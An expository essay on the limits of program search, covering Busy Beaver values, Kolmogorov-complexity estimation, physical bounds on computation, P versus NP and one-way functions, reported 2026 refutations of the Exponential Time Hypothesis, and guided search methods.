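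In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long such machines can run before halting. The Busy Beaver value $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps that any $n$-state machine takes before it halts, starting from a tape of 0s. No program can compute $S(n)$ for every $n$. Such a program would solve the halting problem, because an $n$-state machine still running after $S(n)$ steps will never halt. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could rule out another five-state machine that runs longer before halting.

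An online collaboration called bbchallenge ruled it out in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which a computer has checked in full. The proof avoids examining most of the 17 trillion machines by filling in their tables only as needed. The procedure starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it reaches a blank entry, and then branches into the possible ways of filling that entry. If the first entry is "write 0, move right, stay in the same state", the machine moves right forever and never uses its other nine entries, so this one observation settles all $21^9$ machines that share the entry, about 794 billion of them. The procedure also skips machines that differ only in their state names or in the direction of their first move. Together, these steps left 181,385,789 machines to examine.

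| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine and looking for loops | 175,373,810 |
| Finding a closed set of configurations, from short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 |
| The same, from repeated words on the tape | 6,577 |
| The same, using certificates found in advance | 40 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Converting it to a machine already settled | 24 |
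| Individual proofs | 13 |

A configuration consists of the machine's state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape. The machine can never halt if some set of configurations includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. Computers found such sets automatically for about six million machines.

None of the automatic methods worked on the thirteen machines in the last row. One machine, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after about $5.4 \times 10^{51}$ steps. Another keeps two counters in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence, and would halt if the counters ever went out of sync. Skelet #17, the last to be solved, needed a proof of almost 7,000 lines.

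Checking the whole proof takes about 45 minutes on a 13-core laptop. A collaboration of hundreds of people spent two years developing the methods, building on decades of earlier work. Most of the machines never halt, and the search succeeded because its methods could rule out huge families of them without running each one to the end.

### Why six states are so much harder

There are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ six-state machines, and the same pruning reduces them to about 33 billion, which is few enough for computers to handle. In May 2023, contributors had yet to decide 1,458,704 machines, according to the bbchallenge wiki. The wiki's *BB(6)* page (2026), which counts equivalent machines once, listed 1,314 undecided machines in January 2026 and 608 in October.

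Some of these may stay undecided for a very long time. A machine called Antihydra effectively starts with the number 8 and repeatedly applies a simple rule: an even number $x$ becomes $3x/2$, and an odd number becomes $(3x-1)/2$. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. The machine halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues report a probabilistic estimate of less than 1 in $10^{224{,}000{,}000}$ for the chance of this, but nobody has proved that it never halts. The rule resembles the Collatz problem, a puzzle about halving even numbers and tripling odd ones that has been unsolved for decades. The wiki lists many other six-state machines with similar obstacles.

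Machines that do halt can also be a problem. The six-state record holder runs for more steps than a tower of exponents $10^{10^{10^{\cdots}}}$ containing eleven million tens. No computer could run it to the end one step at a time. People showed that it halts by finding rules that compress enormous numbers of steps into one. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of $S(6)$.

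With more states, the machines can encode well-known mathematical questions. One with 25 states halts if and only if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. Another, with 748 states, halts if and only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, they can't prove that this machine runs forever, so they can't prove the value of $S(748)$ either, no matter how much computing power is available.

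### Estimating the universal prior by brute force

An approximate search can give up on slow machines instead of proving what they do. In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) did this to estimate algorithmic probability, a version of the universal prior that counts only programs that print exactly the given string and then halt. They stopped each run after 500 steps. They used a slightly different kind of five-state machine, with $22^{10}$ or about 26.6 trillion possible tables, but symmetries cut the number they had to run to fewer than 10 trillion.

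They then counted how often each string appeared among the outputs. A theorem of Levin's connects this frequency to Kolmogorov complexity:

$$K(x) \approx -\log_2(\text{frequency of } x)$$

For example, if one in 1,024 halting machines outputs a certain string, the string's estimated complexity is 10 bits. The search produced estimates for every string up to 11 bits long and most strings 12 to 16 bits long.

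The cutoff of 500 steps was a judgement, since $S(5)$ was still unknown. *Algorithmic Complexity for Short Binary Strings Applied to Psychology* (2011) describes a check on how much it missed, which ran 12.3 billion randomly chosen machines for up to 5,000 steps. A deeper uncertainty comes from Levin's theorem, which concerns programs of every length on a universal machine and holds only to within a constant number of bits. For 12-bit strings, that constant could be larger than the quantity being estimated. Soler-Toscano and colleagues offer statistical evidence that their rankings are stable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this stability.

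They also warned that exponentially more computing would increase the length of the strings only linearly. So far they have been right. According to *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation Using a Reusable Code-Based Block Decomposition* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), the available tables still rest mainly on the five-state machines, and six states require sampling or a partial enumeration. A full six-state enumeration would cover about 3,600 times as many machines as the five-state one. For longer strings, researchers cut the string into short blocks, look up each distinct block and add a few bits for repeats. A block that occurs eight times adds its own complexity plus 3 bits to the estimate, rather than eight times its complexity.

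### What a computing budget buys

A simple formula describes how far any search of this kind can get. If no program is the beginning of another, there are at most $2^{\ell}$ programs of up to $\ell$ bits. Running each for $t$ steps takes at most $2^{\ell} \cdot t$ steps, so a budget of $B$ steps covers every program up to a length of about

$$\ell \approx \log_2 (B/t)$$

Doubling the budget extends the search to programs only one bit longer. Universal search divides its time differently, but its bound of $2^{\ell} \cdot t$, for a program of length $\ell$ that runs in time $t$, also doubles with each extra bit of length if $t$ is fixed.

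The world's AI chips in late 2026 are roughly equivalent to 30 million chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second. Running all of them for a year would give about $10^{30}$ operations, or $2^{100}$. If every operation counts as one step and each program gets 1,000 steps, this is enough to run all programs of up to about 90 bits, the length of eleven characters of text. Counting every operation as a step is generous, because these chips are built for multiplying tables of numbers and would run arbitrary programs much less efficiently. But if the estimate of total operations is wrong by a factor of ten, the maximum program length changes by only about three bits.

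With the same budget and no pruning, running every eight-state Turing machine for 1,000 steps would take less than a day. The nine-state machines would take about 17 years and the ten-state machines about 180,000 years. A thousand steps is also very little, since the five-state record holder needs 47,176,870 to finish. Giving every program that many steps would reduce the search's reach from 90 bits to 74.

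### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Better chips would increase the budget, but physics limits how much. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Before the erasure, a memory cell may be in either of two states. Afterwards it is in a known one, so the memory has become more orderly, and by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must become at least as much more disorderly. The minimum heat is

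$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is $2.87 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit. One joule therefore pays for at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ erasures, a figure that Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use as a yardstick.

The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or $1.12 \times 10^{20}$ joules. If a perfectly efficient computer used all of it, the number of erasures would be

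$$\frac{1.12 \times 10^{20}}{2.87 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{40} \approx 2^{135}$$

If each step erases one bit and each program gets 1,000 steps, all the world's electricity, used with perfect efficiency, could run every program of up to about 125 bits. That is only 35 bits more than the estimate for 2026.

Cooling the computer lowers the minimum energy it needs, but on a warm planet even an ideal refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel the gain. Without that cost in energy, running at 3 kelvin instead of room temperature would make the minimum a hundred times smaller and let the search cover programs almost seven bits longer.

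### The maximum speed of a computation

Landauer's principle limits the energy that a computer turns into heat. A separate limit on its speed depends on how much energy it contains. Hans Bremermann proposed a version in 1962 by combining $E = mc^2$, which converts mass to energy, with $E = hf$, which relates energy to frequency through Planck's constant $h$. Together they give one kilogram of matter a frequency of about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ per second, which Bremermann took as the maximum number of bits it could process each second.

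In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin (not the Leonid Levin of universal search) proved a related theorem. A physical system with average energy $E$ above its lowest possible level can pass through at most $4E/h$ fully distinguishable states per second. One joule allows $6 \times 10^{33}$ changes per second. A kilogram of matter would allow $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ if all its mass were usable energy, four times Bremermann's figure. No one knows how to build such a computer, which would resemble a contained nuclear explosion.

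Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to the whole universe in 2002. The part of the universe that could have affected us contains roughly $10^{69}$ joules, counting the energy in its matter, and is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Multiplying this energy by the age and the rate per joule gives around $10^{120}$ operations, or $2^{399}$.

| Budget | Operations | Reach at 1,000 steps per program |
|---|---|---|
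| The world's AI chips for a year (2026, rough estimate) | $10^{30}$ | about 90 bits |
| The world's electricity for a year, at Landauer's minimum | $3.9 \times 10^{40}$ | about 125 bits |
| One kilogram of matter for a year, at the Margolus–Levitin speed | $1.7 \times 10^{58}$ | about 183 bits |
| The universe so far, on Lloyd's estimate | $10^{120}$ | about 389 bits |

If the whole universe had been a computer testing programs since it began, it would not yet have tried every program as long as a 50-character line of text.

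### Reversible and quantum computers

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, and a computer can in principle avoid most of these. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can keep a record of each step, copy out its answer and then run backwards to clear the record. An exhaustive search could do this for every failed program and carry little more than a counter in memory from one program to the next.

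Takahashi and Hayashi give a simple example in which copying information seems to need almost no energy. A computer can copy a string of bits into a blank memory by flipping each blank bit wherever the original has a 1. Repeating the operation undoes it, so no information is lost, and the heat released can be as small as desired. However, they point out that the copy requires a blank memory, and clearing that memory for reuse takes the Landauer minimum of energy again. The heat also approaches zero only if the computer runs more and more slowly. Reversible computing could therefore take a search past the 125 bits in the table, but it would need more time and memory. It would still be subject to the Margolus–Levitin limit and Lloyd's estimate, which cover reversible operations too.

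Quantum search looks more promising because it halves the exponent. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that picks out one correct item among $N$ in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, provided it can quickly check whether an item is correct. Searching $2^{\ell}$ programs would then take about $2^{\ell/2}$ tests. Other researchers proved that no quantum algorithm can do better if the check is the only way to learn which item is correct.

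Quantum search halves the exponent, which doubles the program length it can reach, but only if the tests run one after another. A quantum computer that could test a million programs per second, which is far beyond present machines, could search about $2^{90}$ programs in a year. Doubling its running time would add two bits. Doubling the number of computers would add only one, just as with ordinary hardware, because each computer would search its own half of the programs. Even if all of Lloyd's $10^{120}$ operations formed one long quantum search, it would reach less than 800 bits, while the one-kilobyte solver from the earlier universal search example is 8,192 bits long.

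### Measuring intelligence per joule

Some researchers have tried to derive limits on intelligence from the energy needed to erase bits. In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) divides a system's power consumption $P$ by an intelligence score $I$, a weighted average of its performance on a fixed set of tasks. If two systems score 0.8 but one draws 20 watts and the other 2,000, their ratios are 25 and 2,500 watts per unit of intelligence.

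Perrier's lower bound on this ratio takes two steps. A system that needs $N$ irreversible operations over a period $\tau$ uses power $P = F N k_B T \ln 2 / \tau$, where $F$ measures how far its hardware falls short of the ideal. Perrier then assumes that the score is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, so that $I \le \alpha N$ for some constant $\alpha$. Dividing one by the other gives

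$$\frac{P}{I} \ge \frac{F\, k_B T \ln 2}{\alpha \tau}$$

The result depends on the second step. Perrier defends it by arguing that planning involves merging possible histories and overwriting memory, but acknowledges that it is unclear how far the assumption generalises. Bennett's construction gives a reason to doubt it, since a computer with enough time and memory can plan reversibly. Nobody has measured $\alpha$, so the formula can't be used to calculate how many watts any real system needs.

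Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, proves a limit on how much a reusable structure, such as a trained network or a special circuit, can speed up a whole class of tasks. If the structure contains $m$ bits of information about what the tasks have in common, the speed-up is at most $2^{m}$, up to a constant factor. For example, if describing their common features takes 100 bits and the structure supplies 60 of them, the search shrinks from $2^{100}$ candidates to $2^{40}$. A table of stored answers provides no such gain, because it doesn't help with new tasks.

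This is the budget formula in another form, since Perrier assumes that finding a solver takes time proportional to $2^{\ell}$. The theorem therefore describes how information shortens an enumeration, and doesn't limit methods that never enumerate. Perrier adds that storing the information takes energy, so the structure has to be used often enough to save at least that much. But the physical minimum for 60 bits is under $2 \times 10^{-19}$ joules, so nearly all the energy used in practice must go into finding the right 60 bits.

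Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures of intelligence instead of a single score. One is the number of bits a system learns about its environment per joule. The other is the number of bits of control it gains per joule, meaning how many different outcomes its actions can reliably produce. For learning, they derive an upper limit of $1/(k_B T \ln 2)$ bits per joule of heat, the same $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ as before. They argue that a learner can't know more about its environment than its data reveal, and that an earlier result in physics limits how much it can absorb from data for a given amount of heat. The limit assumes a constant temperature and a memory that the system keeps reusing, and it includes the energy needed to clear that memory. They suggest a similar scale for control but don't prove it.

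Takahashi and Hayashi also compare two language models from the Pythia family. The larger, with 1 billion parameters, needs 2.98 bits to encode each token (a word or piece of a word) of a test text, and the smaller, with 410 million, needs 3.44. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about $4.5 \times 10^8$ bits. Training it took an estimated $4.4 \times 10^9$ joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule. That is more than twenty orders of magnitude below the physical limit, but the comparison is loose because the limit concerns a different quantity from text compression, and the figure would double if the test text were twice as long. Takahashi and Hayashi say that such numbers depend on the chosen conventions, and attribute the inefficiency of current training to algorithms and engineering rather than thermodynamics.

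### Searching without trying everything

Physical limits prevent a search that runs each candidate separately from getting through all programs of even a few hundred bits, and no plausible improvement in hardware will change that. But these limits apply to the number of candidates a system can try, and there is no comparable limit on the length of the solutions it can find. The Busy Beaver proof settled nearly 17 trillion machines while examining about one in 92,000, because a single argument often covered billions of them.

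The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for around $2 \times 10^{29}$ bit erasures a year at Landauer's minimum. If testing each program took 1,000 erasures, the brain could test every program of up to about 88 bits in a year. People regularly write working programs thousands of times longer than that, so they must be finding them by some means other than exhaustive search.

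## Could a fast algorithm replace the enumeration?

Enumeration is a very slow way to find a short program that fits some data. A cleverer algorithm might work out the program directly from the data. Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm could do this in general, but several theorems connect the question to whether secure encryption is possible.

### P versus NP

No algorithm can always find the shortest program that fits some data, but one can if the programs have a time limit. Suppose we want to know whether any program of at most 100 bits prints certain data within a million steps. We can check a candidate program by running it for a million steps.

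NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question is still open, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reported in December 2026.

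If P = NP, a short series of questions could replace the search. The searcher first asks whether a suitable program begins with 0, writes down 0 if so and 1 otherwise, then does the same for each later bit. A hundred questions would reveal a 100-bit program, where enumeration might have to try $2^{100}$ programs. The searcher could find the shortest program by asking whether a suitable 99-bit program exists, then a 98-bit one, and so on.

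Showing that a program is the shortest is otherwise much harder than showing that it works. Eurasia Review describes a similar gap in the travelling salesman problem. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Calculating its length was easy, but proving that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing time on one computer.

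Even if P = NP, the search might still be impractical, because an algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps also runs in polynomial time. P = NP would allow close estimates of the total weight of all time-limited programs that fit the data, which prediction requires. But AIXI also has to plan. Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1985 that planning in which choices alternate with chance events is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has shown that P = NP would make those problems easy.

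### A sequence from a 256-bit seed

A one-way function is fast to compute, but no fast algorithm can invert it on typical outputs. More precisely, when the input is a random string of $n$ bits, then for every $c$, any polynomial-time algorithm's chance of finding an input that gives the same output falls below $1/n^c$ once $n$ is large enough. Multiplying two large primes may be an example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. If P = NP, there are no one-way functions. Nobody has proved that they exist, even assuming that P ≠ NP.

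A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can reliably tell apart from coin flips. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator passes every such test exactly when no polynomial-time method can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. In 1999 Johan Håstad and three colleagues published a way to build such a generator from any one-way function.

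For example, suppose a generator's instructions take 2,000 bits, and it stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The instructions and seed together form a 2,256-bit program that prints the whole sequence within seconds, so the universal prior gives the sequence a weight of at least $2^{-2256}$. Each time Solomonoff induction predicts a bit wrongly, it has given the true bit a probability of at most one half, so the weight of the data seen so far at least halves. Solomonoff induction can therefore make at most 2,256 mistakes in a million predictions, compared with about 500,000 for random guessing.

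An observer who knows the generator but not the seed has enough data to identify the seed after about 300 bits of output. A wrong seed matches 300 bits with probability about $2^{-300}$, so the chance that any wrong seed among the $2^{256}$ possibilities matches by accident is roughly one in 18 trillion. But trying all the seeds takes about $10^{77}$ tests. At 1,000 operations per test, the world's AI chips would need around $10^{50}$ years.

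No known feasible method predicts the next bit of a well-designed pseudorandom generator's output better than chance. Restricting the search to fast programs doesn't help either, because the generator is itself fast. People have tried and failed to break such generators for decades, which is evidence that they are secure but not proof.

### Hard in some cases or hard on average

P versus NP concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP) fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be very rare. An algorithm that failed to find the shortest time-limited program for only one data set in a billion would be nearly as useful as one that never failed. One-way functions require problems that are hard on average and a way to generate hard problems together with their solutions. A person does this by choosing a seed and running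 the generator.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions are closely tied to $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within a time limit. For every polynomial time limit $t(n) \ge (1+\varepsilon)n$ with $\varepsilon > 0$, the following two statements are equivalent:

- One-way functions exist.
- $K^t$ is mildly hard on average. This means that for some polynomial $p$, no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that uses random bits, can compute $K^t$ exactly on more than a fraction $1 - 1/p(n)$ of $n$-bit strings.

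*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) adds that the second condition must hold at all sufficiently large lengths. For instance, if $p(n) = n^2$, every fast algorithm must get at least one in a million strings of 1,000 bits wrong.

Liu and Pass construct a one-way function from the hardness of $K^t$. Their function takes a program and its length, runs the program for $t$ steps, and returns the length and the output. Inverting it means finding a program of a given length that prints a given string, so anyone who could invert it could find the shortest such program by trying each length in turn. For the converse, the output of a pseudorandom generator has a short, fast program, while a truly random string almost never does. An algorithm that computed $K^t$ well enough could tell the two apart, which would break the generator.

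The theorem has limited bearing on finding patterns in real data because it concerns strings chosen uniformly at random. Fewer than one in $2^{100}$ of those strings can be shortened by more than 100 bits, so an algorithm could fail on every such highly patterned string and still count as successful.

The gap between worst-case and average-case hardness may be all that separates the question of whether P equals NP from the question of whether one-way functions exist. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) reports that Liu and Pass found a problem that is NP-complete, if randomised translations between problems are allowed, and that is mildly hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. Nobody has shown that if this problem is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average.

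### Prediction without one-way functions

In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin, the inventor of universal search, proved that if one-way functions don't exist, a fast algorithm can do much of what Solomonoff induction does. Later authors call the method universal extrapolation. The method uses a function that treats random bits as a program, runs the program for $t$ steps and returns the first $n$ bits it prints. As in the universal prior, each program of $\ell$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell}$.

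If no function is one-way, a fast algorithm can invert this one. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed earlier that it can also choose among the matching inputs with nearly the right probabilities. It returns a random program that fits the data so far, and running that program further gives a prediction. In the example of 2, 4, 6, 8, where a 10-bit and a 15-bit program both fit, it would pick the 10-bit program about 32 times out of 33. Sampling and running many programs this way gives an estimate of each continuation's probability.

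The theorem has several conditions:

- One-way functions don't exist.
- The data come from a source that a polynomial-time program with access to random bits can simulate. The predictor doesn't need to know this program.
- The predictions are accurate on average over the data that the source produces, but may be wrong for some data sets. The predictor's running time is polynomial in the length of the data, the time limit and the inverse of the error allowed.
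- Strictly, the guarantee covers infinitely many data lengths, but not necessarily all of them, because a function may fail to be one-way at some lengths only.

The running time also hides a large constant. The method is accurate on average over all programs, but a source that takes $d$ bits to describe may account for only $2^{-d}$ of that average. The proof guarantees good predictions for that source only if the overall error is about $2^d$ times smaller, which takes correspondingly longer to achieve. For a long description, this constant could be as impractical as the one in universal search.

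In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023), Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima extended the result. Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. Hirahara and Nanashima showed that in Pessiland, Solomonoff induction would be feasible on average for data from an unknown source that a polynomial-time program can simulate, even if the source changes over time. A learner could also do almost as well as the best rule in a given class of fast rules, even if none of them fits the data perfectly.

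Their learning algorithms also have a guarantee for individual data sets, but the running time grows exponentially with the data's computational depth, which is roughly the difference between $K^t$ and ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program for some data has 100 bits but is very slow, and the shortest fast program has 1,000 bits. The depth is then about 900 bits, and the time limit is around $2^{900}$ steps. Data whose shortest program is also fast have a depth near zero.

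For data that a fast program can generate, the answer therefore depends on whether one-way functions exist. If they do, some of these data are unpredictable for every fast method, even though a short program generates them. If they don't, a single fast method can predict nearly as well as the ideal predictor on average, though its constants may be enormous.

### Why nature need not behave like a cipher

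If one-way functions exist, some sources are unpredictable, but it doesn't follow that most natural ones are. Cryptographers design ciphers so that changing one bit of the seed changes about half of the output. Many physical processes are much less sensitive to small changes. For example, a small error in measuring a planet's position causes only a small error in predicting where it will be next year.

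Chaotic systems fall in between. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that an observer may be unable to predict such a system's exact state far ahead but can learn how often it will be in each kind of state. Similarly, a forecaster can't tell whether it will rain on a particular day next year but can predict how many days will be rainy.

The success of science and machine learning suggests that feasible methods can find many useful patterns. This evidence is one-sided, because people notice the patterns they find but don't know how many they miss. Besides, an agent that has to perform well in every computable environment has to perform well in encrypted ones too, even if these are rare in nature.

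### Epiplexity

A sequence from a secure pseudorandom generator is simple for an observer with unlimited computing power but looks random to everyone else. Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information relative to an observer's computing limits. Their measure, epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), is the amount of structure that an observer with those limits can extract from data.

Suppose an observer can use only models that run within a time limit $T$, where a model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible data $X$. The best model $P^*$ is the one that gives the shortest total description:

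$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \text{ within time } T}\Big\{\ell(P) + \mathbf{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the model. For the best model, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable. Suppose a 50,000-bit model reduces a million bits of data to 600,000, for a total of 650,000, and a 1,000-bit model reduces the same data to 700,000, for a total of 701,000. If these are the only choices, the first model is best because its total is smaller, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. For a million pseudorandom bits from an unknown seed, the best feasible model is a fair coin, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits.

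Finzi and colleagues use this measure to address three apparent paradoxes in the classical theories of information.

The classical theories imply that a deterministic computation can't add a meaningful amount of information. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games, started with only the rules and a short learning algorithm. Its large trained network therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, yet contains useful knowledge. An observer without enough compute to repeat the training gains information from the finished network.

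The order of the data can matter, even though learning $X$ and then $Y$ gives as much information as learning $Y$ and then $X$. Language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, and a one-way function is easy to compute in only one direction.

Finally, an observer with limited computing power may need a model with more structure than the process that produced the data. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict the grid perfectly by running the rules. One with less can instead learn about the moving shapes that emerge and how they collide, which may take a longer model than the rules.

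One can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a neural network and adding up how far its loss, the number of bits it needs per token, stays above its final value. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 over a billion tokens, the estimate is a billion bits. Finzi and colleagues report that such estimates track how well networks handle unfamiliar data, and help explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. But they caution that the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to a particular task. The estimate also depends on the network and its training. The exact definition requires the best of all models within the time limit, and finding that model is another search over programs.

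### The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In a 3-SAT problem, each condition involves at most three of $n$ yes-or-no variables, and the question is whether some assignment satisfies every condition. The problem is NP-complete, and trying all assignments takes about $2^n$ tests. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ steps.

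On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof found by one of their AI models. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$, which contradicts ETH, but it still grows faster than $n^{0.99}$.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise an independent review, though Eurasia Review notes that taking part doesn't mean certifying the result.

 

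The review was still under way in early December. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof checker Lean confirmed a time bound slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper, but still strong enough to refute ETH. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page alternative proof in November, which they call elementary and self-contained. Genewein and colleagues describe the AI results as candidate refutations, while Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false. Given several proofs and a machine check, ETH is probably false.

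The practical gain is tiny. If we ignore the constant hidden in the $O$ and use logarithms to base 2, the new exponent is no smaller than $n$ at 65,536 variables and falls to half of $n$ only at $2^{256}$ variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that one family of these algorithms gains nothing on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

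The theoretical gain extends well beyond 3-SAT. In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) showed that if a machine can guess and check an answer in $t$ steps, an ordinary algorithm can determine whether a correct guess exists in $2^{O(t/\sqrt{\log t})}$ steps. They divide the machine's run into short stretches, try every pattern of movement between blocks of its tape, and turn each pattern into a set of constraints that the new algorithms solve.

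This doesn't help with the 256-bit seed, because the saving depends on how long a guess takes to check, not on the guess's length. If checking takes a million steps, trying every seed takes about $2^{276}$ steps, while the new bound, again ignoring constants, is around $2^{224{,}000}$. Strassle and Subercaseaux also note that the general result fails if the machine can consult a random black box. The saving therefore comes from examining how the check works, so a search that only runs each program and looks at its output can't benefit.

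Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out algorithms that take $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. Most results that relied on ETH still hold, with slightly smaller exponents. A separate conjecture, still open, is that when conditions may involve any number of variables, no algorithm can take substantially fewer than $2^n$ steps, ignoring a factor that depends on the number of conditions. This conjecture is closer to program search, where checking a short guess may be complicated.

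One-way functions could exist even if ETH is false, since the new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the result doesn't directly break existing encryption. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutations. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

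## How does past experience shorten the search?

People rarely solve a problem from scratch. A programmer who needs to sort a list calls an existing sorting function, and a mathematician cites a known inequality instead of proving it again. The bound for universal search doesn't account for this reuse, because it assumes a programming language that is chosen before the first problem and never changes.

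### Making useful programs short

Achille and Soatto trace the remedy for long searches to Solomonoff, who proposed in 1985 that a solver should use its past successes to shorten the descriptions of future solutions. Each bit removed from a solution's description halves the bound on universal search's running time.

Suppose a solver consists of five routines of 40 bits each, or 200 bits in total. If all five come from earlier solutions and the agent keeps a library of 1,024 such routines, it can name each one in 10 bits. The solver then takes 50 bits, and the bound falls by a factor of $2^{150}$, or about $10^{45}$.

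The weights of all programs can't add up to more than 1, so shortening some programs must lengthen others. But the agent can limit the lengthening to one bit by starting every program with a bit that indicates whether it uses the old language or the new one. The solver in the example then takes 51 bits, and if the library is useless, the bound only doubles.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (2004) lets programs for new tasks reuse programs that solved earlier ones. After practising on a simpler task, it found a program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 30 disks, the shortest solution takes over a billion moves, but the program that generates them is short. DreamCoder (2021) alternates between solving tasks and looking for parts that its solutions share. In one run, it learned to find the largest number in a list, used that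 to find the $n$th largest, and then used that to sort the list.

### Searching with a learned guide

A library stays the same while the agent works on a problem. A learned policy can adapt its guesses at every step. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and three colleagues published Levin tree search, which applies Levin's idea to problems that require a sequence of choices, such as the moves in a puzzle or the steps in a proof. The policy gives each possible next choice a probability, and the probability of a partial solution is the product of the probabilities of its choices. The search always extends the partial solution with the lowest cost, where

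$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{number of choices so far}}{\text{probability under the policy}}$$

If a solution takes $d$ choices and has probability $\pi$ under the policy, the search extends at most $d/\pi$ partial solutions before finding it.

The proof uses the fact that a partial solution's cost never falls as it gets longer, because each added choice increases its length and can't increase its probability. So when the search reaches a solution of cost $c$, every node it has extended costs at most $c$. If a branch has length $d_i$, probability $p_i$ and cost at most $c$, then $d_i \le c \cdot p_i$. The number of extended nodes can't exceed the combined length of the branches, and the branches' probabilities add up to at most 1, so the search has extended at most $c$ nodes.

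For a problem that takes 20 choices among 10 options each, the bound depends on the policy as follows.

| Probability given to each right choice | Bound on nodes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (blind guessing) | $2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 0.5 | about $2.1 \times 10^7$ |
| 0.8 | about 1,700 |
| 0.9 | about 165 |

The first bound is loose, since the whole tree of choices has only about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ nodes. At a million nodes per second, searching them all would take about 3.5 million years. A search guided by the policy that gives each right choice a probability of one half would take at most 21 seconds.

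The policy must never come close to ruling out the right choice, though it doesn't have to favour it. If the policy gives each of twenty right choices a probability of 1/2, the bound is 21 million nodes. Lowering just one of those probabilities to 1/1000 raises the bound to 10 billion, and if it is lowered to zero, the search never finds the solution.

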